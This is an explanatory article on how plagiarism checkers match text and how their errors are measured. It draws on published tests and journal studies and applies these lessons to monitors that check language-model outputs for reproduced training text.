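# What automated plagiarism detection teaches about monitoring model outputs for reproduction

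## How text matching works and how its errors are counted

Text matching is the automated search for passages of one text that also occur, exactly or nearly, in another. Schools, universities and journals have used it for more than two decades to look for plagiarism, and the products they buy to do this are usually called plagiarism checkers. More recently, companies that build AI language models have begun to run the same kind of search on their models' outputs, because a model can reproduce text from its training data, some of which is private or under copyright. These companies also run other programs over the outputs to stop dangerous content or actions. Those programs work differently, but like text matching, they miss some things they should catch and flag some that are innocent. How much experience with plagiarism checkers can teach about the newer monitors depends on how text matching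 works and how its errors are counted.

### From a sentence to a score

Plagiarism checkers can easily find an exact copy of a whole file, but finding one borrowed paragraph is harder because they have to search the whole reference corpus, the collection of texts against which they compare a document. The corpus of Turnitin, whose checker many universities use, holds billions of current and archived web pages, papers that students around the world submitted earlier, and thousands of periodicals and other publications. Comparing an essay with each of these word by word is impractical, so checkers commonly reduce every text to a small set of numbers and compare those instead.

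Winnowing is a well-documented way to do this. *Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) presents the method along with experience from MOSS, a service for finding copied programming homework that one of the three had run since 1997. For example, the text to protect might be "The river froze early that winter, and the mill stopped for three months."

The program first normalises the sentence, making capitals lower case and removing punctuation, because these differences should not matter. A checker for program code may also replace every variable name with the same letter, so that renaming variables does not hide copying. The program then splits the result into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. Schleimer and colleagues used characters, but this example uses whole words because they are easier to follow. With n = 3, the thirteen words give eleven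 overlapping n-grams. A hash function turns each n-gram into a number, always the same number for the same n-gram. The hashes below are invented and short, but real ones are long enough that two different n-grams almost never share a number. The right half of the table shows the same sentence after someone has changed "early" to "late" and "stopped" to "closed".

| Original n-gram | Hash | After the edit | Hash |
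|---|---|---|---|
| the river froze | 62 | the river froze | 62 |
| river froze early | 17 | river froze late | 54 |
| froze early that | 85 | froze late that | 29 |
| early that winter | 40 | late that winter | 81 |
| that winter and | 71 | that winter and | 71 |
| winter and the | 33 | winter and the | 33 |
| and the mill | 58 | and the mill | 58 |
| the mill stopped | 24 | the mill closed | 12 |
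| mill stopped for | 90 | mill closed for | 67 |
| stopped for three | 49 | closed for three | 38 |
| for three months | 76 | for three months | 76 |

Storing every hash would produce an index larger than the documents themselves, so the program keeps only some of them. Keeping every tenth hash doesn't work because adding a single word at the front shifts all the positions, and the copy may then share no stored hashes with the original. An older method kept the hashes divisible by some fixed number. This works regardless of position, but it leaves gaps. In half a million web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of more than 29,900 characters in which the method had kept no hashes, so it would have missed a copy of anything inside that stretch.

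Winnowing closes the gaps by sliding a window over the sequence of hashes and keeping the smallest hash in each window. With a window of four, the original sentence has eight windows, whose smallest values are 17, 17, 33, 33, 24, 24, 24 and 24. The program keeps 17, 33 and 24 as the sentence's fingerprints. So few hashes remain because neighbouring windows tend to have the same minimum. For a window of w hashes, the expected share of hashes kept is 2/(w + 1), or about 2% for a window of 100, and the result of the web test was very close to that.

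The method guarantees that two texts sharing a run of at least w + n − 1 words, six in this example, have at least one fingerprint in common. Such a run fills a complete window in both texts, and identical windows have identical minima. Shared runs shorter than n words never register, and whether runs of intermediate length do is a matter of chance.

The edited sentence falls into this middle zone. Each changed word changes the three n-grams that contain it, leaving five of the eleven intact. The longest unbroken run, "that winter and the mill", is five words long, one word too short to guarantee a match. Winnowing the right-hand column gives the fingerprints 29, 33 and 12. The original also has the fingerprint 33, so the program finds the match. But if "late that winter" had happened to hash to 20 instead of 81, the one window that kept 33 would have kept 20 instead, and the two sentences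 would have shared no fingerprints, even though eleven of their thirteen words are the same.

Changed words break longer n-grams even more often. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) describes how the preprint server arXiv checks new papers for overlapping seven-word n-grams, which takes under a minute for a day's 500 to 1,000 submissions and revisions. The example sentence has seven n-grams of that length, and none survives the two changes. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) approximates an n-gram's probability of surviving as (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the share of words changed. By this formula, when one word in ten changes, about 73% of three-word n-grams survive but only 48% of seven-word ones. When one in five changes, the figures are 51% and 21%.

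Short n-grams also produce chance matches, since a phrase like "winter and the" surely occurs in thousands of unrelated texts. Schleimer and colleagues report that for each kind of document there is a value of n at which the matches are mostly real copying, and that a slightly smaller value brings in many obviously false ones, though they say they never tested this formally. Someone still has to set a threshold, the match length or score above which the system raises a flag, and every threshold misses some real copies in order to exclude chance matches.

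The program then looks up fingerprints in an index that lists the documents and positions where each one occurs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), which uses winnowing to trace AI-written code back to its sources, reports that MOSS ignores the most common hashes and looks up the rarest first. The last step is to join neighbouring hits into passages. Olsen and colleagues do this by subtracting each hit's position in one text from its position in the other. The difference stays nearly constant along a copied passage but varies widely among scattered coincidences.

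Requiring hits to form a chain can prevent many false flags. Olsen and colleagues tested this on 2,000 difficult queries. Half contained a lightly altered passage of about half a page from a Wikipedia article, and the other half were articles they had reshuffled and paraphrased until no long passage remained. With the system set to catch 90% of the real copies, 68% of flags were correct when it only counted shared fingerprints, and all were correct when it required the hits to form a chain.

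The last step is to compute the similarity score, the share of the document that the system finds in its reference corpus. This score depends heavily on the steps before it. For the edited sentence, a system that counts only the words under the matching fingerprint reports 3 of 13, or 23%. If it extends the match in both directions until the texts diverge, it reports 5 of 13, or 38%. A system that had stored every n-gram would report 11 of 13, or 85%. Schleimer and colleagues found that such percentages were useful to their users, but much less useful than seeing the matching passages marked in the text.

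### Why a match is not yet plagiarism

*Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová et al., 2020) uses Teddi Fishman's definition, under which someone plagiarizes when they use words, ideas or work that belong to an identifiable source, without attribution, where others may legitimately expect original authorship, and in order to gain something. Text matching helps test only the first of these conditions, and only for words. A quotation with quotation marks and a footnote is attributed, so it is not plagiarism, but it matches its source just as closely as the same passage copied without attribution.

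Turnitin says on its help page that it does not check for plagiarism, that no particular score counts as acceptable or perfect, and that correctly cited sources, bibliographies and common phrases all show up as matches. Foltýnek and colleagues likewise hold that a person must always judge whether a case is plagiarism.

Shared sources also produce innocent matches. Two essays that quote the same poem will match even if neither author has seen the other's work. Students who build on code their instructor handed out will all match, so MOSS lets the instructor submit that code separately and excludes matches with it. Such shared material is abundant on the open web. In a sample of 20,000 pages, Schleimer and colleagues found that 82% of fingerprints occurred only once, but one n-gram appeared 3,270 times, and the most common strings were menus, legal disclaimers and repetitive code.

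"False positive" therefore has more than one meaning. Schleimer and colleagues write that nobody has ever reported one from MOSS, but they mean hash collisions, in which the two texts do not actually share the passage. For a student under suspicion, a flag on a properly quoted paragraph is a false positive too. Plagiarism can also leave no match when the copier takes an idea, translates, or paraphrases thoroughly. Olsen and colleagues say that their method does not aim to detect extensively rewritten or translated works.

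### What a model memorizes and what an output monitor compares

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts to fit a huge body of text. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain how it writes in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary comes next. After "The dog barked at the", "cat" might get a higher probability than "moon". A separate rule then picks a token, either always the most likely one or by a weighted random draw, and the process repeats with the longer text.

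The weights contain no readable files, and for most training text they capture only general patterns. For some passages, though, training makes the original wording so much more likely than any alternative that the model can reproduce it. This storage of particular training text in the weights is called memorization. Lemley and Cooper describe an extreme case in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given a short snippet from the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book. The same procedure applied to Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced plausible prose but did not reproduce the book. Text that is repeated in the training data is more likely to be memorized, but nobody can yet predict in general what a model will have memorized.

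A capable model can complete many ordinary phrases correctly without having seen the particular passage. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how often this happens. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data of the model OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its training had ended, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it continued with the true wording. For endings of 10 tokens, it did so in 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the others, so predictable text accounted for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. For endings of 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the 0.04% turned out to be contamination from the training data. As with "winter and the" in a student's work, a short match may only reflect common phrasing. Longer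 matches are better evidence of memorization, but there are fewer of them.

A second distinction is between verbatim and near-verbatim reproduction. Verbatim reproduction repeats a long string of existing text exactly. Near-verbatim reproduction is output that a reader would call a copy although some characters or words differ. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures near-verbatim reproduction by counting the fewest token replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn the output into the original, and accepts anything up to a fixed limit. A limit of zero accepts only verbatim copies.

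Their example from *The Great Gatsby* shows how much the choice between exact and near matching matters. Given the beginning of a passage, Llama 1 13B produces Fitzgerald's exact continuation with a probability of 14.3%. Its most likely continuation, at 14.8%, is a slightly different version, and another variant has a probability of 6.7%. An exact-match test would catch the first and miss the other two, although the three together account for at least 35.8% of what the model writes at this point. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia text, including near-verbatim continuations raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%.

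An output monitor is a program that checks what a model writes or does, before or after it takes effect, and blocks, alters or flags it. Some output monitors are classifiers, which are trained to sort text by learned features and don't compare it with a source. Those that look for reproduction are text matchers, which work like plagiarism checkers, with the model's output in place of the student's essay. Microsoft offers one to companies that build on language models. It compares outputs with known song lyrics, news articles, recipes and selected web content, and a separate check compares them with code from the public platform GitHub. Microsoft's guidelines set the limit at 11 words of a song's lyrics or 200 characters of a news article. Google Cloud's documentation lists "RECITATION" as a reason a model's output can end, meaning that a check flagged the text for "unauthorized citations"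 and stopped the generation midway.

Such a monitor compares the model's output with a reference corpus chosen by its operator, since no one has a list of what the model has memorized. The corpus may contain much that the model never saw and lack much that it did. Microsoft's selected web content, for instance, consists of a single site, the health portal WebMD, and its index of code ends on 6 April 2023. A snippet posted on GitHub in 2024 therefore passes as original. A clean record for a product is also poor evidence about the model inside it because, as Lemley and Cooper point out, a filter may keep memorized text from ever reaching users.

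### Counting the errors

Three numbers describe how well any such system performs. Recall is the share of target items that the system flags, so a checker with 90% recall misses one copied essay in ten. The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually targets, which is the number that matters to the person holding a flagged essay. A fourth number, the base rate, is how common target items are among everything the system checks.

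People readily confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a given flag is wrong. The two can be very far apart, and the base rate is what separates them:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the total number of flags. Suppose a system with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% checks one million documents.

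| Base rate | Copied documents | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | about 91% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | about 48% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |

The system is the same in every row, but the share of flags that are correct falls from ten in eleven in the first row to one in twelve in the last. Perfect recall would raise precision in the last row only from about 8% to 9%. Raising it to 90% would require a false positive rate of 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the current rate. When the target is rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate.

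This is also a reason to read test results with care, since a test set usually contains a far larger share of copies than real use does. In the benchmark of Olsen and colleagues, the base rate was 50%. The simpler method's flags were right 68% of the time, which by the formula means it flagged about 42% of the innocent queries. If one query in a hundred were a copy, its precision would fall to around 2%. Precision in ordinary use should be higher than that, because the benchmark's innocent queries were deliberately difficult, but the drop shows that a precision figure means little without its base rate. The chain method made no false flags among 1,000 innocent queries at the settings in question. That result is still statistically compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 0.3%, which at a base rate of 0.1% would make roughly three in four flags wrong.

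Showing that a false positive rate is low requires testing many items that should not be flagged. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used 5,000 passages from outside the training data, so they could not establish a rate below one in 5,001, or about 0.02%, however well their test performed. The rate also depends on what counts as one item. If a system wrongly flags one passage in 10,000 and each document contains a hundred passages, it will wrongly flag about one document in a hundred, assuming the errors are independent.

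Recall is harder to measure outside the laboratory, because a system has no record of the copies it misses. The base rate can be just as hard to measure. Lemley and Cooper distinguish extraction, in which somebody deliberately prompts a model to reproduce training text, from regurgitation, in which the model does so without anyone intending it. They note that researchers have rarely studied how often regurgitation happens. Without knowing this, an operator cannot tell what share of a monitor's flags are correct, even with a good estimate of its false positive rate.

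The harm from a wrong flag depends on what happens next. An instructor can open a similarity report, compare the passage with its source, and dismiss the match in a minute. But instructors may not do this, because people tend to accept a system's flag or score, or the absence of a flag, without checking (reviewer overreliance). With an output monitor, there may be no one to review the flag. In one of Microsoft's own scenarios, a coding assistant withholds the suggestion that matched. Evaluating a plagiarism checker or an AI monitor therefore means asking what it compares with what, what it misses, what it wrongly flags, how rare its target is, and who, if anyone, reads the flags.

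## The test of fifteen plagiarism checkers in eight languages

The fullest evidence on how much plagiarism checkers find comes from a test that Foltýnek and colleagues ran between November 2018 and November 2019. The nine researchers belong to the European Network for Academic Integrity, and one of them, Debora Weber-Wulff of the Berlin university HTW, had worked on such tests since 2004. The researchers planted the plagiarism in the documents, so they could measure recall (the share of plagiarism a checker finds), which a school using a checker normally cannot do. They also varied the source of the text and how they disguised it, and both greatly affected the results.

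### How the team built and graded the test

In the summer of 2018 the team wrote to 63 vendors, and 20 agreed to take part. The team excluded three systems that do not search online sources and one whose web interface accepts only 150 words. Another vendor withdrew after the documents were submitted. The remaining fifteen ranged from Turnitin, with 15,000 institutional customers, to Dupli Checker, a free website whose operator the team could not identify.

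The eight languages were Czech, English, German, Italian, Latvian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish. For each one, the researchers took a Wikipedia article and four or five pages from another public source. Working by hand, they copied a third of each text unchanged, replaced words with synonyms in another third, and paraphrased the rest. They also combined five sources into one document, switching sources about every hundred words, and made three versions of it: one copied, one with synonyms substituted, and one paraphrased. Another document was the English Wikipedia article on plagiarism detection, half translated by Google Translate and half by a person. They also included an original text in each language that was not online and had never been submitted to a checker.

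The team uploaded everything at times the vendors did not know and left every system on its default settings. It used no sources with restricted access, because one vendor had complained that Turnitin's exclusive access to publishers' databases gave it an unfair advantage. This made the comparison fairer, but the results may understate how well Turnitin works for its customers.

The team ignored the similarity percentage that each system reports. This percentage does not measure how much of a document is plagiarized, and it can mislead. For example, if a system holds an old version of a Wikipedia article while other websites carry newer copies, one large borrowing may appear as many small matches from different sources.

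Two or three people read each report and graded it from 0 to 5. A system got 5 points for finding all or almost all of the copied text, 4 for a major portion, 3 for more than half, 2 for half or less, 1 for a very minor portion, and 0 for one sentence or less. If two graders differed by no more than a point, the team took the average. These grades are a coarse measure of recall, not percentages, so an average of 2.5 does not mean that a system found half of the text.

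### Rewording

The table gives the best grades for each method and the average of all fifteen systems, calculated from the grades that Foltýnek and colleagues published.

| Method | Best grade, all sources | Average of the fifteen | Best grade, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 3.2 (Urkund) | 2.4 | 5.0 (Urkund) |
| Synonyms | 2.7 (Urkund and PlagiarismCheck.org) | 1.9 | 4.6 (Urkund) |
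| Paraphrase | 1.7 (PlagiarismCheck.org) | 1.1 | 2.8 (PlagiarismCheck.org) |
| Translation | 1.1 (Akademia) | 0.3 | not graded separately |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the checkers' grades moderately, and paraphrasing cut them by about half. This is roughly what to expect from systems that look for shared runs of words, since rebuilding a sentence leaves fewer runs intact than swapping a few words. The researchers add that a source can be reworded in so many ways that no system can try them all.

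Small differences in the table mean little. PlagiarismCheck.org, for instance, scored slightly higher on synonyms (2.7) than on plain copying (2.6), though replacing words is unlikely to make copying easier to find. The drop from copying to paraphrase is much larger, and it appears in all fifteen systems.

Nearly all the checkers failed to detect translated plagiarism. In the translated documents, they matched only the reference lists, which stay the same in any language, although some also matched parts of a Slovak text translated into Czech because the two languages share many words. The researchers advise teachers to look closely at a paper whose matches are mostly references. This is a weak clue, though, because two original papers on the same subject will cite many of the same works, and some systems leave out reference lists by default.

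The exception was Akademia, a system from Kosovo that analyses meaning and lets the user choose a language to check for translation. Its grade fell only from 2.1 for copying to 1.1 for translation. It did no better partly because its database was much smaller than its competitors', at least in the languages tested.

A checker can also translate a document first and then search for matches. Turnitin released a trial version of such a service seven years before the test, according to Campus Technology's *Turnitin Adds Translated Plagiarism Detection* (2012). The service translated students' work into English from Spanish, German, Turkish and other languages. Turnitin still scored only 0.3 for translation in the test. The default settings may have left the feature switched off, in which case the grade reflects what an ordinary user would get rather than what the software could do. *A Simple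 and Effective Method of Cross-Lingual Plagiarism Detection* (2023) notes that this approach is difficult in general because many language pairs lack a good translation system and translating whole documents takes a lot of time and money.

### Sources missing from the corpus

Urkund found essentially all of the text copied from Wikipedia but scored only 3.2 for copying overall. Eight other systems scored between 4.5 and 4.9 on copied Wikipedia text, and none scored above 3.1 overall. Most of the gap comes from the reference corpus. Wikipedia is free to download and every vendor has a reason to include it, but a system cannot match other texts unless it holds them or can reach them through a search engine. Rewording cannot explain the gap, because the text was copied the same way in both cases.

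Nearly every checker missed several publicly available sources. Only StrikePlagiarism.com found a 2010 Czech student thesis available on a university's website. Only Urkund found an open-access book in Turkish, which even the Turkish system intihal.net missed. No system found a Slovak paper in an open-access journal.

The grades by type of source follow the same pattern. Averaged over copying, synonyms and paraphrase, the best system's grades were 3.0 for Wikipedia, 2.8 for online articles, 2.1 for student theses and 1.8 for open-access papers. Eleven of the fifteen systems scored 0.3 or less on student theses, but the thesis grades seem to be based on a single Czech thesis, so they are poor evidence about theses in general.

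Grades also differed by language. The best result in each group was 3.5 for the Germanic languages (English and German), 3.3 for Italian and Spanish, and 2.3 for Czech and Slovak. PlagScan, the best system in English with 4.0, got 1.3 in Slovak. Each language had its own set of sources, and a single missing paper could pull down the grade for a whole language, so the low grades may not mean that the software handles Slavic languages badly. PlagiarismCheck.org scored 3.8 in Latvian and only 2.1 in English, which is hard to explain by the size of the language.

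In rough terms, recall is a product of two factors:

recall = share of sources in the corpus × share of passages recognised when the source is there

Suppose a checker's corpus holds 60% of the sources that students copy from, and its matcher recognises 95% of copied passages and 30% of paraphrased ones when the source is in the corpus. The checker's recall is then 57% for copying and 18% for paraphrase, and even a perfect matcher could not raise either above 60%. This calculation assumes that the matcher works equally well on all sources, which is surely not quite true, but it shows why improving only the matcher or only the corpus soon stops helping.

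The detection rate also depends on whether one counts passages or documents. If a student copies from five sources, and each independently has a 60% chance of being in the corpus, the chance that at least one is there is 99%. The checker would show the teacher something suspicious in almost every such essay, although on average it would miss two of the five sources. Foltýnek and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why some systems did better on documents with several sources. In the grades across all sources, six systems did better on these documents, six did worse and three did the same.

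### Original texts

The test included original texts to catch false positives, but the paper gives no separate grades for them. The closest it comes is a usability criterion on whether false positives spoil the report. Eleven systems met this criterion, but Akademia, intihal.net, Plagiarism Software and Unicheck did not.

This does not show that the other eleven have a low false positive rate, because the test included only eight original texts, one per language, and a system with a true rate of about 30% could still flag none of them. Foltýnek and colleagues write that all systems suffer from false positives, by which they mainly mean correctly quoted material that counts as similarity. Some systems did not recognise German or French quotation marks, or quotations set off by indentation. HTW Berlin's *Plagiarism Detection Software Test 2013* (2013), an earlier test in the same series, found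 that some systems reported significant plagiarism in a completely original paper.

### How far to trust the grades

Although the test was large for its field, the grades for each method rest on only sixteen single-source texts and eight with several sources, spread over eight languages. The borrowed passages in the mixed documents were whole paragraphs, so the test provides little evidence about students who combine sources sentence by sentence. Only about a third of the vendors agreed to take part, and they may not be typical.

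People also graded the reports by hand in each system's own interface, so they presumably knew whose report they were reading. Several of the researchers help to organise conferences that receive money from Turnitin, Urkund, PlagScan and StrikePlagiarism.com. They disclosed this and say it did not influence the work. All four companies finished among the top five for coverage, so the order at the top deserves some caution. Any bias towards the sponsors would have improved the results for paraphrase and translation, so it cannot explain why those results were poor.

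### What has changed since 2019

Before the preprint came out in February 2020, vendors had told Foltýnek and colleagues that everything had changed since the test. They had said similar things after Weber-Wulff's earlier tests. Some of the improvements may well be real, but there is little independent evidence either way. The team planned to repeat the test after three years, but no repeat on that scale seems to have appeared.

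The best follow-up is *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021), which Foltýnek co-wrote. It tested only Turnitin and PlagScan but controlled the rewording much more tightly. The researchers made documents from paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, arXiv papers and student theses, borrowing one to ten sentences at a time. They submitted each document unchanged and after running it through tools that replace words automatically. One of these tools, SpinnerChief, replaced about 13% of the words at its default setting and 19% at a stronger one. The table shows the average share of text that each system reported as matching.

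| System and version | Wikipedia | arXiv | Theses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin, unchanged | 98.7% | 84.0% | 5.4% |
| Turnitin, 13% replaced | 74.5% | 58.5% | 4.0% |
| Turnitin, 19% replaced | 50.1% | 38.8% | 1.2% |
| PlagScan, unchanged | 65.0% | 44.6% | 22.3% |
| PlagScan, 13% replaced | 19.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| PlagScan, 19% replaced | 3.1% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

These are the systems' own percentages, and some of the matches were random, so true recall was a little lower, but the effects of both factors are still clear. Down the columns, replacing one word in five halved Turnitin's figure for Wikipedia and reduced PlagScan's to almost nothing. In the first row, where the text was unchanged, Turnitin found nearly all of the Wikipedia text and almost none of the theses. The researchers conclude that Turnitin probably indexes few theses. PlagScan did better than Turnitin on theses, both unchanged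 and with 13% of the words replaced, and worse on everything else, so which system is better depends on what students copy.

Later checks have been smaller. In 2024 an academic at the University of Helsinki submitted his group's published papers to Ouriginal, the product of a merger between Urkund and PlagScan. He recounts in *Ouriginal fails more often than not to detect plagiarism* that the software missed more than half of them, although nearly all were free to read online. It also missed theses in his university's own public collection, while ordinary Google searches for single sentences found most of the texts. About a month after he reported the gaps, the same texts were still missing. This was one person's informal check, and he was plainly annoyed with the product. But he used exact copies, which are the easiest kind to find, so the failures again suggest gaps in the corpus.

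Another small test, *Can AI Tools Reliably and Effectively Detect Plagiarism in Scientific Writing?*, ran papers made up of copied paragraphs through a free web checker. The checker flagged all 90 paragraphs but gave the wrong source for 15 of them.

Much of the other material comes from vendors. Scribbr's *Best Plagiarism Checkers Compared* ranks twelve products and puts Scribbr first, with 4.7 out of 5. In a sponsored article in Times Higher Education, StrikePlagiarism.com now says that it can identify translated borrowing by its meaning. Vendors have also used the 2020 test in their marketing. Ouriginal's company notice *PlagScan and Urkund ranked as top software for plagiarism detection* (2020) presents the two systems as the best in the world. The researchers had classed both as "partially useful" and had placed no system in the class above.

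The market has changed more clearly than the technology. Turnitin bought Ouriginal in 2021, and support for the product ended on 30 June 2026, according to a notice on Ouriginal's *The growing threat of cross-language plagiarism and the challenges in its detection* (2021). Turnitin now owns three of the five best systems of 2019, so universities that used to rely on different corpora may now miss the same copied passages.

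### Applying the results to output monitors

An output monitor that looks for reproduced text has the same two limits, though their relative importance differs. A plagiarism checker can never index everything a student might read, but a company that trained its own model has had access to the training text and could in principle index all of it. A company that sells a filter for other people's models cannot do this, so its position is much closer to Urkund's or Turnitin's.

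Models also reword text differently from students, who paraphrase to escape notice. A model that drifts from a memorized passage usually doesn't do so to evade detection, and it may change only a word or two, as in the example from *The Great Gatsby*. Such output resembles the synonym texts more than the paraphrased ones, so a monitor that tolerates small changes should catch much of it. But a user can also ask the model to paraphrase or translate the passage, and the 2019 results give little reason to expect a monitor to catch such text.

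A single recall figure for a monitor is therefore of little use without the sources and kinds of rewording it was tested on. Turnitin's nine figures in the table above average 46%, which is far from its result for unchanged Wikipedia text or for any of the theses. A developer could honestly report 99% recall for a monitor tested on exact copies of texts in its index, and close to zero for the same monitor tested on translations.

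## Journal screening and rules that punish a percentage

In the tests described so far, researchers planted the plagiarism, and the checkers' mistakes harmed nobody. Journals and universities use the same software on real authors, who can lose a publication or a degree over a flag. The value of a flag depends on how common copying is among those authors, and the harm from a wrong flag depends on whether anybody reads the report as well as the score.

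### What a flag was worth at one journal

The best numbers come from *Genetics in Medicine*, an American medical journal. In *Plagiarism in submitted manuscripts*, Higgins, Lin and Evans (2016) examined 399 manuscripts the journal received between March 2013 and April 2014. They ran each one, excluding bibliographies and quotations, through iThenticate, the checker that Turnitin sells to publishers. Higgins then reviewed every report by hand.

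A manuscript counted as plagiarised if even one sentence in its abstract, introduction, results or discussion shared at least 80% of its words with an earlier paper. Higgins excluded the methods section, where authors often have good reason to repeat a description, and sentences in the category "How else would you say that?", whose technical content can hardly be worded another way.

By this test, 66 manuscripts, or 17%, contained plagiarism. Their average similarity score was 25.8%, against 11.5% for the other 333, but the groups overlapped widely. One plagiarised manuscript scored 9% and one without plagiarism scored 39%, so no threshold could have separated the two groups.

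Higgins and colleagues chose a threshold of 15%, which maximised the sum of recall and the share of innocent manuscripts passed. It flagged 56 of the 66 plagiarised manuscripts, a recall of 85%, and 65 of the 333 innocent ones, a false positive rate of 19.5%. Of the 121 flags, 56 were correct, a precision of 46%. If plagiarism were ten times rarer, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would fall to about 7%.

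The published results allow the same calculation for other thresholds.

| Flag if score is above | Plagiarised manuscripts flagged (of 66) | Innocent manuscripts flagged (of 333) | Precision | Precision if plagiarism were ten times rarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 66 | 222 | 23% | 2% |
| 10% | 63 | 172 | 27% | 3% |
| 15% | 56 | 65 | 46% | 7% |
| 20% | 46 | 31 | 60% | 11% |
| 25% | 31 | 11 | 74% | 19% |
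| 30% | 17 | 4 | 81% | 27% |

(The paper's discussion states that a threshold of 8% would catch every plagiarised manuscript at the price of one false positive in three. Its own table shows that only one innocent manuscript in three would pass.)

The last column is probably the better guide for an output monitor, because a chatbot surely reproduces protected text in far fewer than 17% of its answers. In that column, most flags are wrong even at a threshold that misses three quarters of the plagiarism.

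The 15% threshold would also have saved an editor at this journal only about five and a half hours over more than a year of submissions. Higgins took 5.9 minutes on average to check a plagiarised manuscript and one minute to check an innocent one, so reading all 399 reports took about twelve hours. Reading only the 121 above the threshold would have taken six and a half hours and missed ten plagiarised manuscripts. A threshold would save more time at a university that receives tens of thousands of essays.

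These figures probably overstate the software's accuracy. Higgins judged only the passages that iThenticate had highlighted, so any copying the program missed was counted as original text, and true recall may be lower than 85%. One person made all the judgements. The team also chose the threshold using the same manuscripts it used to measure performance, which tends to make a threshold look slightly better than it will be on new manuscripts.

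### How the base rate moves

Even the 17% depends heavily on the definition of plagiarism. In 35 of the 66 plagiarised manuscripts, the authors had copied from their own earlier papers. Counting only text taken from other people would lower the base rate to about 8%. *Upgrading instructions for authors of scholarly journals* reports that 85 of 754 submissions (11%) to the *Croatian Medical Journal* in 2009 and 2010 shared more than 10% of their text with published sources. The two journals used different definitions, so the gap between 17% and 11% may not reflect any difference between their authors.

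The base rate also varied greatly within *Genetics in Medicine*. Higgins and colleagues found plagiarism in 11 of 232 manuscripts from countries where English is an official language (5%) and in 55 of 167 from other countries (33%). If the checker's recall and false positive rate were the same for both groups, a flag would be right about 18% of the time for the first group and 68% for the second. An editor who noticed this might start to trust flags on Chinese papers and dismiss flags on American ones. That would be unfair to innocent Chinese authors, and the editor can avoid it by spending a few minutes reading the report.

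*Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus*, by Daniel Citron and Paul Ginsparg, gives a broader picture of how much overlap is ordinary. They compared about 757,000 arXiv articles with one another, after removing reference lists and, where they could, quotations. About 2% of the articles shared at least half of their seven-word sequences with another article. The figure was about 7% for reviews, theses, conference proceedings and similar works, and under 0.6% for all other articles.

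A score of 50% would be remarkable in a research article but much less so in a thesis, because physics students commonly build a thesis out of papers they have already published. It is also normal for mathematicians to restate theorems and for experimenters to describe the same apparatus in the same words year after year.

It also matters whose text is repeated. Pairs of articles that shared an author overlapped about ten times as often as pairs in which one article cited the other, and about a hundred times as often as pairs with neither link. So when Citron and Ginsparg looked for habitual copiers, they required roughly 35 sentences of overlap with an author's own earlier work, but only about seven with someone else's.

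Only a minority of authors regularly reused text heavily. Of 127,270 authors, about 11% reused their own text on this scale in at least 24% of their articles. Only 210, fewer than two in a thousand, did the same with other people's uncited text.

Since June 2011, arXiv has responded mildly to such results by attaching a public note stating that the text overlaps with other arXiv articles. About 250 submissions a month, just over 3% of the total, receive the note. The thresholds vary with the type of overlap and are well above what is usual for that type. The note does not mention plagiarism, and arXiv still posts the paper.

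### India's penalty bands

India went much further and tied penalties to the score. In July 2018, the University Grants Commission, which sets standards for the country's universities, issued regulations titled *Promotion of Academic Integrity and Prevention of Plagiarism in Higher Educational Institutions*. They set four levels and cover master's and research theses and the publications of students and staff, but not essays or other coursework.

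| Similarity | Penalty for a thesis | Penalty for a publication |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | None | None |
| Above 10% to 40% | Submit a revised version within six months at most | Withdraw the manuscript |
| Above 40% to 60% | No revised version for one year | Withdraw it, lose one annual pay rise, take no new research students for two years |
| Above 60% | Registration for the degree cancelled | Withdraw it, lose two annual pay rises, take no new research students for three years |

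A repeat offender receives the next higher penalty. If the university proves the plagiarism only after awarding the degree, it suspends the degree for a period.

The check ignores attributed quotations, reference lists, tables of contents, prefaces, acknowledgements, generic terms, laws and standard equations. It also ignores common knowledge and coincidental wording in runs of up to fourteen words. The fourteen-word limit is the same kind of rule as Microsoft's limit of 11 words from a song.

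No penalty is automatic. A complaint goes first to a three-person panel in the department, and one member must know the software well. The panel has 45 days to assess the level of plagiarism and recommend a penalty. A second panel, of four people, with a different chair and at least one outsider, then has another 45 days to review the case and decide. The university may punish only after it has established misconduct "without doubt" and the accused has used up every appeal.

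On paper, people decide and the score only informs them. But although the regulations define plagiarism as taking someone else's work or idea and passing it off as one's own, they sort cases by percentage of similarity. A thesis that restates a stolen idea in new words scores close to zero and falls into the band with no penalty. The regulations also require that the core of the work, including its results and conclusions, have no similarities at all, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% allowance.

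Local rules can be even simpler. When the University of Hyderabad adopted the regulations, it announced that it would permit "a similarity index of 10% only" for theses submitted from January 2019. Under this limit, a student whose thesis scores 12% may never reach a panel, because the university can decline the thesis.

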